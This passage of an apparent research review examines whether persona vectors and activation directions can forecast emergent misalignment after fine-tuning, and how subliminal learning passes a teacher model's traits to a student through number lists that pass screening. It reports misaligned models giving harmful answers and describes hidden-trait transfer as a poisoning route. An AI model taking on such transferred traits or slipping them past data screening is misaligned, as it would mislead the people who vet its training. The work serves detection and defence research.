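The correlation of −0.73 is for groups of up to 20 questions with similar distances, and averaging over a group removes most of the noise. If the errors for single questions were independent, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single questions would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. Li and colleagues also report the layer that gave the best result for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three datasets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training prompts, so distance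 may partly measure how open-ended a question is.

The distance uses only the training prompts, so a dataset of good medical advice and a dataset of bad medical advice with the same questions would give the same distances. Nobody could use this forecast to decide which of the two to reject. It predicts which questions will show a change, while a trait direction is supposed to predict what the change will be. A model could well move along an "evil" direction mostly on questions that resemble its training data.

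*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also uses distance. Researchers trained two models on four behaviours under various system prompts. The further a prompt was from the model's default character, the less the behaviour spread beyond that prompt, though the strength of the relationship varied between datasets.

Li and colleagues did compare distance with a misalignment direction, on a narrower problem. They made small changes to eight questions that preserved the meaning, either paraphrasing them or adding random tokens at the end, and tried to predict which versions would draw more harmful answers. The misalignment direction was the difference between activations for misaligned and aligned answers. A third predictor was a direction fitted by regression to the trained model's "evil" scores on the 822 questions. The table gives the rank correlations, which should be negative for a useful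 distance and positive for a useful direction.

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
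| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The misalignment direction did better than distance in five of the six tests, though only slightly better in one of them. The fitted direction did best in all six, but it isn't an unlabeled alternative, because it comes from the judge's "evil" scores and the label fits it as well as it fits the misalignment direction. Both directions also require a model that has already been trained on the harmful data. The table is therefore mild evidence that a direction tied to harmfulness contains information that distance lacks, but it provides little evidence about forecasts made before training.

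The name "misalignment direction" also doesn't specify which direction to use. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on medical advice had an average cosine of −0.04 with those from models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent.

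### Projections onto 150 random activations

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made a forecast with no trait word and no chosen direction. They ran test questions through Qwen2.5-32B models before fine-tuning and projected each question's activation onto 150 randomly chosen activations. They squared the results, which gives 150 numbers per question:

$$x_{ij}=(\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)^2$$

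where **a**ᵢ is the activation for question *i* and **d**ⱼ is one of the 150. They then used lasso, a form of regression that sets many of its weights to zero, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be. On questions left out of the fitting, the R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, it fell to slightly below zero. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24.1 points, for a forecast that always gives the average, to 16.4 points on the 100-point scale.

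A question's activation reflects its topic, its format and whether it asks for something harmful, and 150 arbitrary projections preserve much of this information. So even if an "evil" direction predicts which questions will draw harmful answers, arbitrary directions might predict them just as well.

The comparison would still put a single named direction at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues fitted up to 150 weights using hundreds of questions whose outcomes they already knew, while a persona vector gives one number and needs no outcomes. Squaring also removes the sign, so an activation far along a direction gets the same value as one equally far the other way. A fairer test would be to add the named projection to the 150 others and check whether the R² rises more than it does with another random projection.

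### The missing comparison

Putting all these results in one table wouldn't show where persona vectors rank, because the figures measure different things. The 0.58 for drift concerns which traits change in which models, the 0.94 for sycophancy concerns the rate in a new subject once the rate in the old one is known, and the −0.73 for distance concerns groups of questions put to one model. The correlation of 0.78 that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found for machiavellianism concerns which of twenty datasets does most harm. Comparing it with drift's 0.58 isn't useful, because drift can't rank those datasets at all.

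None of these studies compares the projection difference on a named vector with its rivals on the same datasets, models and outcomes. *Concept Influence* (2026) makes a related comparison for individual training examples, between methods based on concept vectors and ordinary training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. It reports higher accuracy from combining a concept vector with the model's gradients. However, choosing examples that produce a known behaviour is a different task from forecasting how a whole dataset will change a model.

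For whole datasets, a researcher would fix the vector and the layer, then calculate the projection difference for each dataset. The rivals would be the following:

- the total length of the difference in activations, whatever its direction
- the projection difference on random directions
- the trait scores of whoever wrote the data
- a language model's forecast from reading the data
- the change after training on neutral data of the same size, with the same settings

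After training on every dataset, the researcher would check whether adding the named projection to these rivals reduces the error on datasets left out of the fitting. A lower error would show that the direction adds information that the rivals lack. To show that the direction's name is right, the researcher would also have to test discriminant validity by trying the vectors of other traits in its place.

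Such a study would have to be larger than most studies so far. Suppose the named projection correlated with the outcome at 0.70, a rival correlated with it at 0.58, and the two forecasts correlated with each other at 0.5. The difference would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only with about 130 independent datasets. With twenty, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

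Hunter and colleagues have released their code and data, so a first test would take little work. Someone could extract a vector for each of the 24 traits, project the 24 training sets onto all of them, and compare the results with the spillover the researchers have already measured. The analysis would have to pool traits and models to reach a reasonable sample size, so it should first subtract each trait's average change in each model. Otherwise, drift would make the vectors look more predictive than they are.

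## Does the forecast pick out the named trait or a broader change?

Harmful training data often raise several bad traits at once. Suppose twenty datasets each make a model more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to make things up, and the datasets that raise one of these traits most also raise the other two most. A direction for bad behaviour in general would forecast all three traits. Researchers would call it "evil" if they had extracted it with prompts about evil, or "sycophantic" if they had used prompts about flattery, and could report a successful forecast under either label. A direction's forecasts support its label only if they are more accurate for the named trait than for other traits.

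### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the standard check in "Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix" (1959), which proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. For example, a psychologist might measure sociability and honesty in schoolchildren, each by a questionnaire and by classmates' ratings. As *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) restates the idea, two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should correlate less (discriminant validity).

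The table also includes different traits measured by the same method, because sharing a method can itself make scores correlate. Classmates who like a child may rate her as both sociable and honest. If the two ratings correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the questionnaire, the ratings may mostly reflect popularity.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's requirements to personas played by language models, in 360 tests with 75 personas each. The study covers simulated users, not trait directions, but it gives an idea of how much harder the later requirements are to meet.

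| Requirement for two measures of the same trait | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| They correlate significantly above zero | 99% |
| They correlate more than different traits measured by different methods | 79% |
| They correlate more than different traits measured by the same method | 71% |
| All of the above | 68% |

The weakest traits were creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are close relatives and hard to tell apart in people too.

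Low correlations between different traits don't show on their own that a method can tell those traits apart, because random numbers would also produce low correlations. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, two automatic ways of profiling people from text had an average correlation of only 0.06 for the same trait. The correlations between different traits were similarly low, and the paper counts this as a sign that neither method confuses one trait with another.

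A forecast can use either the projection difference of the training data or the trained model's score on unrelated questions. Here are two invented sets of results for an "evil" and a "sycophantic" direction.

| | Correlation with evil score | Correlation with sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| **Result A:** "evil" direction | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| **Result A:** "sycophantic" direction | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| **Result B:** "evil" direction | 0.85 | 0.35 |
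| **Result B:** "sycophantic" direction | 0.35 | 0.85 |

A paper that tested each direction only on its own trait would report 0.85 in both cases. But in result A, a researcher who swapped the two labels by mistake would hardly notice, since the forecasts would be almost as good. If the two projection differences correlate at 0.9, it would take about 90 independent datasets to show that the gap between 0.85 and 0.80 is not due to chance. In result B, 20 datasets would usually be enough.

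Result A doesn't prove that the directions are general, however. If evil and sycophancy rise together in the trained models, a direction that detects only evil will also forecast sycophancy. Let *r* be the correlation of the "evil" projection with the evil score, and *ρ* the correlation between the evil and sycophancy scores. If the projection is related to sycophancy only through evil, then

$$r_{\text{cross}} = r\,\rho$$

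With *r* = 0.85 and *ρ* = 0.94, the cross-trait correlation is 0.80, as in result A. The problem would then be the choice of datasets. Researchers should therefore report *ρ* and include datasets that separate the traits, such as fawning but harmless praise of bad poems, or cruel but completely frank remarks.

The scoring rubrics can also raise *ρ*. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's instructions for "evil" mention suggestions of "using deception and cruelty as tools", so a manipulative lie could raise the scores for evil, dishonesty and manipulativeness at once.

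### The nearest published comparisons

None of the studies discussed so far reports such a table for forecasts made with persona vectors, so they provide no complete cross-trait baseline, though some provide parts of one.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used eight vectors but compared their projections with only one outcome, the rate of misaligned answers. The machiavellianism vector forecast that rate far better than the dishonesty vector, which suggests the vectors are not interchangeable. But the researchers did not separately score how manipulative or dishonest the trained models had become, so the result doesn't show that either vector forecasts its own trait.

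They also had the trained models answer 50 neutral questions and projected the answers onto the same eight vectors. In all four subjects, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved most, and they moved further when the training answers had been more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this fits a model that states answers it does not believe. If so, the three labels may all describe the same change.

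Hunter and colleagues measured the outcomes, which are the other half of the table. In their successful runs, an untargeted trait typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. The outcomes therefore include a change specific to the targeted trait, which a trait direction could forecast. The ratio would be somewhat higher in ordinary use, because they removed questions on which answers written for one trait also scored on another, and excluded 24 of 240 runs that failed to move their target.

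Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variance in their results, so a vector might predict quite well just by detecting which cluster a dataset belongs to. "General bad behaviour" doesn't adequately describe the changes either, since training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, although some of this may be drift.

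*PERSONA* tested one pair of traits by steering. With the "outgoing" vector held at a constant strength, each added unit of the "compassionate" vector raised agreeableness by 5.3 points on average and extraversion by 0.6. This result supports the label, but the test was fairly easy to pass because psychologists designed the Big Five to be roughly independent, whereas evil, dishonesty and manipulativeness overlap in ordinary use. Even within the Big Five, the "nervous" and "careless" vectors pointed partly the same way, which *PERSONA* attributes to texts in which anxious people are also inattentive.

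Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors for their four traits were distinguishable from one another from early in pretraining. But distinct vectors can still lead to the same forecasts. Suppose activations had three numbers, one for general badness, one for cruelty and one for flattery, and that the "evil" vector was (1, 1, 0) and the "sycophantic" vector (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5. If a harmful dataset's responses differ from the model's own by (3, 0.2, 0.1), its projection difference is 2.26 on the "evil" vector and 2.19 on the "sycophantic" vector. If harmful datasets differ from one another mainly in the first number, the two vectors will rank them almost identically.

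The direction might also represent a neighbouring trait rather than a broader one. In preliminary results from four small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy vector aligned most closely with extraversion. The paper compared only the vectors. Training a model on outgoing but frank responses would test whether the sycophancy vector wrongly forecasts that the model will flatter users.

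### One text, read as the words of two speakers

Nadaf tried to isolate how one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, represents the kind of person speaking, separately from what the person says. The model first wrote a response under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran that response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful one. Because the response was identical in both passes, the difference between the activations can't come from its tone, length or content, as it can in an ordinary persona vector. The difference could still come from the wording of the system prompts, though Nadaf used twelve pairs of descriptions, matched for length, in each subject.

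Nadaf collected these differences at 24 layers and kept the four directions that captured most of them. Four directions span a subspace, which is everything one can reach by combining them, just as two pencils lying at an angle on a table span the tabletop. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, then measured the overlap of each pair of subspaces:

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

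Here *k* is the number of directions in each subspace and the *θ*ᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of this model's 5,120 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.0008. Across the six pairs of the four subjects, the average overlap was 0.513 and the lowest was 0.479. The model evidently represents the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers in much the same way whether they are talking about drugs or software.

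To check whether this was just a matter of style, Nadaf repeated the extraction with contrasts such as formal and casual. The style subspaces overlapped even more across the four subjects, at 0.801, presumably because formal language is much the same everywhere. To compare persona with style directly, Nadaf combined the four subjects into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast. The overlap was 0.182 between persona and style and 0.097 between persona and topic, both below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set beforehand. The persona subspace is therefore mostly distinct from style, though their overlap is well above chance.

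However, style and topic are not rival traits. A test of discriminant validity would repeat the extraction with arrogant and modest speakers, dishonest and honest ones, and lazy and diligent ones. If the resulting directions all overlapped with each other at around 0.5, "reckless" would be too narrow a name. The prompts don't isolate recklessness either, because they pair "reckless" with "harmful" and "cautious" with "helpful". Nadaf cautions that the overlap figures distinguish two measured objects, not the concepts they are named for.

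### What happened when the subspace was missing

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the subspace from its activations at three layers, by subtracting the part of each activation that lies in the subspace. After training, none of the model's answers to a wide range of test questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent when nothing was removed. Removing a random four-dimensional subspace instead gave a rate of 27.5 per cent.

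Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, had the opposite effect. As Nadaf increased the strength in steps, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of responses stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. Nadaf had fixed the subspace before any of this training, so these results are good evidence that it plays a causal role in this model. The random subspace was a weaker control than it looks, because a random four-dimensional subspace normally contains much less of the activations than one built from real contrasts, and Nadaf did not run a control that matched the two on this. Results of this kind can also change with the training method.

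The subspace might have represented only a general departure from the assistant character. It overlapped with the direction for that character, with a mean cosine of 0.565. For a single direction, removing that overlap would leave about 83 per cent of its length (√(1 − 0.565²) ≈ 0.83). Nadaf removed the assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the experiment. Misalignment again fell to 0.0 per cent, and the judge's mean alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the model trained without intervention. Disrupting that one direction therefore doesn't explain the result. The assistant character may also involve other directions, which this control would miss.

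The intervention also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice it was being trained on, and its score for learning that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character, or perhaps any character, rather than a specific tendency to misbehave. The two measures aren't independent, because both come from the judge's alignment scale, and a model that always gives good answers will score zero on both. Asking the model to play a villain and then a harmless eccentric could distinguish these explanations, but Nadaf did not run such a test on this model. When a model was asked to depict a bad author, a related constraint on the weights reduced its preference for in-character answers from 9.31 to 3.50, while a random constraint left it at 9.56.

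Nadaf also found that models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice had moved in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random changes to the weights). This supports the idea that their misalignment has a common cause. But all three datasets consist of reckless advice, so the result doesn't show whether the shared direction represents recklessness or badness in general. In another model, Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code.

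Nadaf's forecast from the first step of training didn't use the subspace, so these results don't show that the subspace can forecast. The forecast also couldn't reliably distinguish harmful data from harmless data. For example, insecure code had a larger first-step effect after Nadaf destroyed its connection to its prompts (0.0316) than when it was intact (0.0192). Since Nadaf forecast only one outcome, the method can't identify a trait.

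### The assistant at one end of the map

Lu and colleagues' map of 240 trait vectors gives some support to the worry that "evil" might mean "not the assistant". They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction ran from traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to traits such as "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". A similar analysis of their 275 characters gave an axis with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The order of the characters along this axis was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

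Any set of vectors has a main direction, and the researchers named this one by looking at which characters lay at its ends. But they also checked where the ordinary assistant fell among the characters. It was almost at the edge of the range on the main axis (0.03, where 0 is the edge and 0.5 the middle) and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the next nine axes. This fairly strongly supports reading the main axis as similarity to the assistant.

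Many bad traits are far from the assistant, so their vectors may share a component pointing away from it. Many harmless traits are also far from it. "Poetic" and "romantic" were among the traits least like the assistant in Gemma 2 27B, as was "goofy" in Qwen 3 32B. A direction that represented only difference from the assistant would therefore flag a dataset of love poems as well as a dataset of threats.

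When Lu and colleagues steered models strongly away from the assistant, the models often wrote in a mystical or theatrical style. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a similar style feature when it compared persona vectors with the features of a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a tool that learns one common set of features from the activations of two models. A feature for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose was among the ten closest features for both the "evil" and "hallucinating" vectors. The paper suggests it may be a general role-playing feature. It can only be a small part of either vector, since no feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any persona vector, and the "evil" vector also aligned with features for violence and manipulation.

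Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70 per cent of the variation between characters, so one axis is not enough to describe them. Trait vectors could therefore represent something more specific than distance from the assistant. A researcher could test this by subtracting the assistant component from the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors and repeating the forecasts. If each vector still forecast its own trait and the cross-trait correlations fell, the shared component would have been hiding a real difference between the vectors. If both forecasts failed, the vectors had probably been measuring distance from the assistant.

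### A darker character or a cruder one

All of this assumes that a misaligned model has moved from one character towards another. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it may also have become worse at playing characters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code. Each model then played 100 different people, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and filled in a questionnaire about moral values as each one. It answered every question ten times per person.

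After training on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the rating scale more often. On a second questionnaire, about personality, GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 29.8 per cent of the time before training, 27.1 per cent after secure code and 60.4 per cent after insecure code. The models' answers also became less repeatable. On the moral questionnaire, the measure of stability fell by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code, but also by 60 per cent after secure code, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning itself. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, which is evidence against general damage to their abilities.

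Costa and Vicente looked for the same change in the activations of Qwen3-235B by giving it 1,000 persona descriptions. If *λ*ᵢ is the variance of the activations along the *i*-th of a set of perpendicular directions, the effective number of dimensions is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Four variances of 5 give 4 dimensions, while variances of 17, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.4. Moving every persona the same distance towards evil would leave the number of dimensions unchanged. After training on insecure code, the number at the last layer was 10.5 per cent lower than before, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. The effect is therefore small outside the final layers, and it comes from one training run for each dataset.

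The questionnaires also give some evidence that training on insecure code doesn't simply move models towards a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness as less important. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both highly. This evidence applies to the particular characters that Costa and Vicente tried. A deceitful character could also claim to value kindness, and models' answers about themselves can be a poor guide to what they do.

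The characters became cruder and less stable after training on insecure code, but they didn't merge, so "collapse" may be too strong a word. The average answers given for different people moved further apart, by 70 per cent on average, which one wouldn't expect if the model could no longer tell them apart. Costa and Vicente connect this with the extreme ratings. For example, two people whose answers were 2 and 3 might now answer 0 and 5.

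Researchers extract a trait direction from the original model, which plays characters well. But if training then makes the model erratic, its answers may have higher "evil" projections because they are more extreme, without being more malicious. Scoring the trained model for consistency as well as evil would show whether the forecast predicts both equally well.

### Datasets that would separate the names

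A direction labelled "evil" might be better described as "reckless speaker", "not the assistant" or "degraded persona". All four names fit the finding that a model trained on harmful advice behaves badly elsewhere. They lead to different predictions for datasets that have some of these features without the others. The table gives the projection difference expected under each name.

| Name | Harmless pirate talk | Careless but well-meant advice | Careful, methodical cruelty | Contradictory but harmless answers |
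|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Reckless speaker | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Not the assistant | High | High | High | High |
| Degraded persona | Low | Low | Low | High |

The researcher would also train a model on each dataset, because a direction could give the expected projections and still fail to forecast behaviour. For example, suppose the pirate-talk dataset has a high projection difference, but the model trained on it talks like a pirate and treats people kindly. That result would be evidence against the label "evil" and for the label "not the assistant".

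For Nadaf's subspace, "not the assistant" is the least convincing of these names, since removing the assistant direction made no difference. "Degraded persona" fits poorly with the coherent answers that Nadaf got by adding the subspace to the original model. Coherence doesn't rule that name out, though, because GPT-4o still scored 95.8 out of 100 for coherence after training on insecure code, even though its answers in character had become much less repeatable. "Reckless speaker" is closest to Nadaf's prompts, but "bad character" fits the results just as well. Only a comparison with other bad traits could decide between them.

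## What happens when the training data carry no readable trace of the trait?

Datasets of pirate talk or methodical cruelty could distinguish between rival labels for a direction, but anyone reading them would see what they contained. The most extreme out-of-context test is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs with no readable connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers.

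Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual subliminal learning experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists, and afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give an example in which a teacher prompted to love owls continues the list 817, 53, 29, 751, 372 with 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857.

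Training on numbers can transmit a character as well as a favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained a student on numbers from a teacher playing a pirate, and the student then introduced itself as the captain of a pirate ship. They screened their data strictly. In the data for cats, a second model looked for nines (because cats have nine lives) and for the sequence 99, 97, 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII.

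### How the preference passes to the student

Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt pushes the teacher's activations along a direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar push. To test this, they computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{teacher}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\left[\mathbf{a}_0(\text{cat},x)-\mathbf{a}_0(\text{neutral},x)\right]$$

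$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{student}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\left[\mathbf{a}_1(\text{neutral},x)-\mathbf{a}_0(\text{neutral},x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request for numbers, "cat" and "neutral" are system prompts, **a**₀ is an activation of the original model, and **a**₁ is an activation of the trained student. Both activations come from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written anything. The teacher's vector resembles a persona vector, except that it comes from requests for numbers rather than from answers that show the trait.

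During training, the student's shift became increasingly similar to the teacher's vector. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine stayed at about 0.1. When the researchers removed the component that all their traits shared, each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's, while its cosine with the other teachers' vectors was typically near zero. Most work on persona vectors lacks this kind of discriminant evidence. However, the measurements were made after training, and traits such as loving cats and talking like a pirate are easy to tell apart.

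Blank and colleagues then tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary for the preference.

| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's vector, sufficiency | Steer a teacher that has no cat prompt, and train a student on its numbers | The student names cats much more often |
| Teacher's vector, necessity | Remove the vector while the prompted teacher writes | The student acquires almost no preference |
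| Student's vector, sufficiency | Steer the original model, with no training | The model names cats much more often |
| Student's vector, necessity | Reset the trained student's position along the vector to the original model's | Over half of the effect disappears |

These results are good evidence that such a direction produces much of the effect. But "a single steering vector" is a loose description, because for Qwen2.5-7B the teacher's vector came from layer 23 in one test and layer 20 in the other, and the student's came from layer 10. The researchers also acknowledge that the vectors don't account for the whole effect.

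### Which preferences transfer

If the vector carries the preference, students shouldn't learn to prefer an animal when its vector can't make the model prefer it. Blank and colleagues extracted a teacher vector for each of 16 animals, steered the original model with it, and recorded the highest rate at which the model named the animal. They separately trained a student for each animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the steering rate and the rate at which the student named the animal was 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal, and the students trained for those animals didn't acquire the preference.

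The peacock was an exception. Its vector steered well, but the student had not learned the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, the student showed the preference about as often as steering produced it. The initial failure therefore seems to have been due to too little training, although allowing extra training only for the exception makes the theory harder to refute.

This forecast is impressive for data made of numbers, but unlike a projection difference, it uses nothing from the dataset. The researchers knew which animal each teacher preferred and predicted whether that preference would transfer. They could not have used the method to predict what a model would learn from an unknown list of numbers. With only 16 animals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is also wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Both rates come from asking about favourite animals,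 so part of the correlation may only reflect how readily the model names each animal.

Strong steering can make a model name an animal in answer to any question, including one about its least favourite. In two further models, the researchers therefore counted only settings at which the model named the animal in fewer than 10 per cent of its answers to such negative questions. This check supports the label "loves cats" over "mentions cats", since answers about favourites alone would fit both labels.

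Even a correct label for the teacher's trait may not describe what the student learns. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 colours in Qwen2.5-7B and found that a student sometimes shifted more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's preferred colour.

### Random vectors and other models

Blank and colleagues also replaced the system prompt with a steering vector while the teacher wrote its numbers. Some vectors had a clear meaning, such as happiness or pirate speech, and others were random. Every student learned its teacher's vector, with a cosine above 0.5 within the first 1,000 training steps. But students picked up a trait only from vectors that visibly changed behaviour when used for steering. Since the students of randomly steered teachers moved along unlabelled directions, movement along a direction during training can't by itself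 support the direction's label.

The numbers also have little effect on a different model. Qwen2.5-7B named the cat 2.0 per cent of the time before training and 67.7 per cent after training on numbers from a copy of itself that preferred cats. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the same numbers changed the rate by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Students didn't acquire the preferences of teachers from another family either. Blank and colleagues found that steering each model with its own vectors helped it predict its own numbers, but steering OLMo-3-7B this way made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

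Hadley and Gultepe attribute this to accidental connections in the weights, which a copy of the model shares and a different model doesn't. When they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student, the transferred preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama-3.1-8B. If the numbers carried the preference through learned associations, such as one between cats and nine, the noise should have weakened the effect. The experiment shows that accidental connections can carry a preference, but not that they do so in the original models.

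### Reading the data by activation and by gradient

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the unmodified model's activations reveal the animal before any training. They ran 512 number lists from a steered teacher and 512 from the unmodified model through the unmodified model, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations. This is nearly a projection difference, since the second set is the model's own answers to the same kind of request. They then computed the cosine between this difference and the steering vector for each of several animals.

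The correct vector didn't stand out. For a given dataset, the projection onto each vector is the cosine multiplied by the same length, so projections would not have identified the correct animal either. Adding the mean difference to the model's activations didn't change its preferences in any coherent way.

Gradients worked better. The gradient at an activation gives the small change that would most increase the model's error on the data, and the opposite change would most reduce it. In Gemma, the average gradient for each dataset clearly matched the vector for that dataset's animal. Steering with these gradients moved the model's preferences moderately towards the right animals. In Llama, the match was weaker and steering had no coherent effect.

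An invented example shows how the two readings can differ. Suppose a model continues a list with 3 or 7 equally often, and adding the "cat" vector raises the probability of 7 to 60 per cent. When the model reads the teacher's lists, the extra sevens shift its mean activation by a tenth of the difference between reading a 7 and reading a 3. This shift has nothing to do with cats. The gradient depends instead on what would make the model write more sevens, which includes adding the "cat" vector.

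The argument doesn't depend on the example. Let **g**(*y*) be the change in the activation that most increases the log-probability of a continuation *y*. Averaged over the model's own continuations, **g** is zero, for the same reason that training on a model's own answers has no average effect at first. If the teacher adds a small vector **v**, then to a first approximation

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}[\mathbf{g}]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\left[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g})^2\right]\geq 0$$

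The teacher's data therefore push the student along **v** whenever **v** affects the numbers at all. The formula doesn't depend on what **v** means, so it applies equally to a random vector. A match between the gradient and an "evil" vector would suggest that something like that vector had shaped the data, but it would not show that "evil" is the right name for it.

Hadley and Gultepe also warn that they had a short list of correct vectors to compare, which someone screening unknown data would not have. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tries to avoid needing such a list by estimating the transferred direction from fine-tuning updates without being told the trait. When the researchers greatly amplified the estimated direction, the model mentioned the trait in answers on unrelated subjects. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the student's weight changes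 with directions for words, which requires training the student first.

Wang and colleagues predicted several changes in preference by adding the data's mean activation to the original model, which appears to contradict the failure of activations as predictors. However, their training examples were screened only for keywords and meaning, and ordinary text can pass such a screen while still containing faint associations. On data that taught a bias about New York City, the model's activations gave the city's name a higher probability than on normal data, and the gap grew as the model read further. A projection might well work on data of this kind and fail on Hadley and Gultepe's number data.

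### Two vectors for one animal

Hadley and Gultepe's gradient results all concern teachers steered with an added vector. For teachers given a system prompt instead, they found no sign of the animal in either activations or gradients. In some cases, the students of prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as strongly as the students of steered teachers, but their activations did not shift noticeably towards the animal's vector until just before the output, and then only slightly. The activations of the steered teachers' students shifted sharply towards the vector at the layer where the teacher had received it.

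Blank and colleagues report the opposite for prompted teachers. Their students came to resemble the teacher's vector. After they subtracted the gradients on ordinary numbers, the gradients on numbers from the cat-prompted teacher also pointed towards that vector. Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement.

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
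| Source of the "cat" vector | "You love cats", compared with a neutral system prompt | "Tell me about cats", compared with the mean over 55 animals |
| Task during extraction | Continuing numbers | Describing the animal |
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Gemma 2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layers compared | Teacher and student at the same layer, averaged over all layers | The student at every layer with a vector from layer 14 (Gemma) or 21 (Llama) |
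| Where they measured the student's shift | The marker that opens the assistant's turn | The tokens of the number lists |
| Training lists | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The label "cat" may cover two directions, though neither study tested this hypothesis. "You love cats" may produce a direction for having a preference, and "Tell me about cats" one for having cats as the topic. Prompted students would then resemble only the first. The three distinct "evil" vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues make the idea somewhat plausible. Either direction could still make a model answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. A researcher could test the hypothesis by extracting both vectors from one model at the same layer and comparing each with the same prompted students.

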